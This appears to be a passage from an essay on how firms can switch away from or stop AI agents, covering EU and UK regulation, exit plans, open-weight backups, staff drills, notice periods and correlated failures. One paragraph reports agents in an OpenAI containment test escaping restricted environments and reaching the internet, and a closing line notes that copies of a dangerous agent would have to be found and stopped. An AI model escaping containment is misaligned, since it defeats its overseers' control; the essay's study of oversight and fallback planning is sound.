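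The Data Act probably covers most AI agents that run on a provider's computers. It does not mention agents, but its definition of a cloud service is broad enough to include software that customers use over the internet. The customer can take its own data and the data that its use of the service generates, but not the provider's trade secrets. The ledger clearly belongs to the firm. It is less certain whether the firm can also take everything the agent has learned about its suppliers, and a new agent might not be able to use that information.

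Fees are only part of the cost of switching. Suppose moving to the free rival costs the bookkeeping firm 25, of which 3 is the provider's charge for exporting data. Abolishing the charge lowers the cost to 22 and the provider's price from 12.5 to 11. The firm still has to test the new agent and connect it to the bank. The Act also allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a provider could recover some of the lost fees that way.

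The law seems to have influenced prices before it applied. In early 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing cloud customers to move their data out. It is unclear whether more customers will leave as a result. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. Some of those who stayed were presumably satisfied, and some may have used the threat of leaving to get a discount.

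Banks and insurers in the European Union have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A firm must have an exit plan for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and set out how to move the work to another supplier or back in-house, and the firm must test the plan sufficiently. The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service for an adequate transition period. Before signing, the firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier.

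DORA covers digital services in general, so a bank that let an agent approve loans or process payments would need such a plan if the function were important enough. This duty is close to what the stopping-cost argument supports, because the customer must prepare an alternative before trouble starts. Complying costs money every year, and the plan may never be useful. There is little public evidence of how well these plans work, since few banks have had to leave a major supplier quickly. The bookkeeping firm has no such duty, and DORA does not impose one on hospitals.

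The United Kingdom can supervise important suppliers directly. Under rules in force since January 2025, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The company must then test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents, and prepare for an orderly end to its services. An AI provider could qualify, but a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any company, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to move faster. Rules of this kind do more to keep a supplier running than to help a bank stop using it.

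Open-weight models give firms another way to leave a supplier. Their makers publish the trained model, so a firm can run a copy that nobody can withdraw. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A gap remained in September 2026, when Xiaomi reported that its best open model scored 46 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading closed model scored 58.

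A backup can be weaker than the best model, as long as it does the firm's work well enough until the firm finds something better. The agent's bookkeeping is worth 100 a year to the firm. If an open model could do work worth 75, the firm would lose 25 in a year without its provider, instead of the 80 it loses when it has to hire and train new bookkeepers. However, the firm would need computers to run the model, someone to maintain it and software connecting it to the accounts. It could rent the computers, but then it would depend on their owner. The firm would also have to test the model on its own invoices, because a general score can't show how it handles a foreign branch's taxes.

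### Staff and drills

A firm can also protect itself by keeping people who can do the work. In the bargaining example, it was worth paying the bookkeepers a retainer of up to 25 a year just to keep the price down. The benefit is larger if the managers might also need to stop the agent for safety reasons. With the bookkeepers available, they could stop it when the probability of a safety problem reached 3%, instead of waiting until it reached 8%.

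Retained staff need practice, and they may need it most in the parts of the job that are hardest to see. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising when an instrument had failed. Similarly, a bookkeeper whose practice is limited to typing in a few invoices by hand each month may keep only the least important part of the skill.

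Drills can reveal such gaps because they force people to complete the whole job. The September incident at OpenAI shows why written assurances are a poor substitute. IANS quotes the company as admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and, in some cases, reach the internet. OpenAI was testing containment, but an exit plan can fail for the same reason, for example if it states that the old ledger will open in another program and nobody has tried it.

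A drill takes working time and may cause errors. A hospital should not test its fallback by letting inexperienced doctors treat emergency patients without help, so it might start with a quiet ward or a simulation. Pilots' training and hospitals' practice for computer failures make drills without AI agents a reasonable precaution, but there is little direct evidence about them, and nobody seems to have compared firms that hold them with similar firms that don't.

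### Limits on the provider's discretion

Notice periods restrict the provider and give customers time to find alternatives, but they don't make those alternatives any better. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, or about nine weeks, before it retires a publicly released model from its service for developers. A bookkeeping firm that needs 30 weeks to hire and train replacements would still spend about 21 weeks without proper accounts, unless it could move to another agent.

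Companies can also interpret their promises loosely. After restoring GPT-4o in August 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model. When OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026, ChatGPT users got about two weeks' notice. A contract requiring a fixed number of days' notice would have given them a term they could enforce.

In November 2025 Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This means it could bring a withdrawn model back. But the commitment doesn't require Anthropic to let anyone use the model, so a firm that relies on it gains hardly any protection.

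A provider bound by a long notice period has to keep old models running, which takes computing power that it could use for new ones. It may charge customers for this. The provider also needs an exception for emergencies, because nobody should have to run a dangerous agent for 60 more days. But if the provider alone decides what counts as an emergency, the customer has little more security than it would without the notice period.

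### The European duty to provide a stop button

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a safe halt. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

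This duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force that July and postponed it. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

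The duty covers any agent whose use is high-risk, whether or not its maker calls it an agent. It would usually cover an agent that screens job applicants, but generally not one that keeps a company's books. The duty has not yet applied anywhere, so there are no results to judge it by.

Even where it applies, the duty deals more with the ability to stop the AI than with what happens afterwards. An energy company could install a stop button and train staff to press it, yet have nobody who can balance the electricity network once the AI is off. The Act says that backup plans may help make high-risk systems robust, but it does not require the company to keep an alternative to the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction by focusing on whether people can take back delegated work in practice, rather than whether they have a formal right to. An exit plan like those DORA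 requires of banks would prepare the energy company to operate without the AI.

### When the alternatives fail together

Many of these remedies assume that a customer can turn to a second provider, but both providers may fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects a large share of internet traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users. A firm that paid for one as a backup to the other could have lost access to both that morning.

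Suppose each of two providers has a 2% chance of being unavailable on payday. If their failures are independent, both will be down on 1 payday in 2,500, but if half of each provider's failures come from a service they share, that rises to about 1 in 100. The second contract still helps, but far less than the firm would expect from each provider's record.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers and the models guessed independently, they would agree in a third of such cases. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes tended to be, even between models from different companies.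 A firm that stops one agent because it misreads a tax rule may therefore find that the replacement misreads it too, and a firm that uses one agent to check another may trust their agreement too much.

Most leading AI companies depend on advanced chips made in Taiwan, so Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to manufacture more of its own. A blockade of Taiwan would make computing scarce over the following months, although machines already in use would keep running. All the providers might then raise their prices or ration access at the same time.

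This objection is strongest against using a second provider as insurance, and matters less when the danger is that one provider will exploit its customers. Two companies that use the same chips and the same network can still compete on price, and if one demands a firm's customer data, the firm can switch to the other. When OpenAI threatened to leave, Cursor could fall back on Claude, and it made no difference to the negotiation whether both models would have failed in the same storm.

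A fallback protects against a shared failure only if it differs in the part that fails. An open-weight model on the firm's own computers would survive a Cloudflare fault, but it might repeat the same tax error. A bookkeeper would probably catch the error, and could work through the outage if the firm kept a copy of the ledger outside the provider's cloud. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that more copies of an agent can make matters worse if the agent is the source of the danger, because someone then has to find and stop them all.
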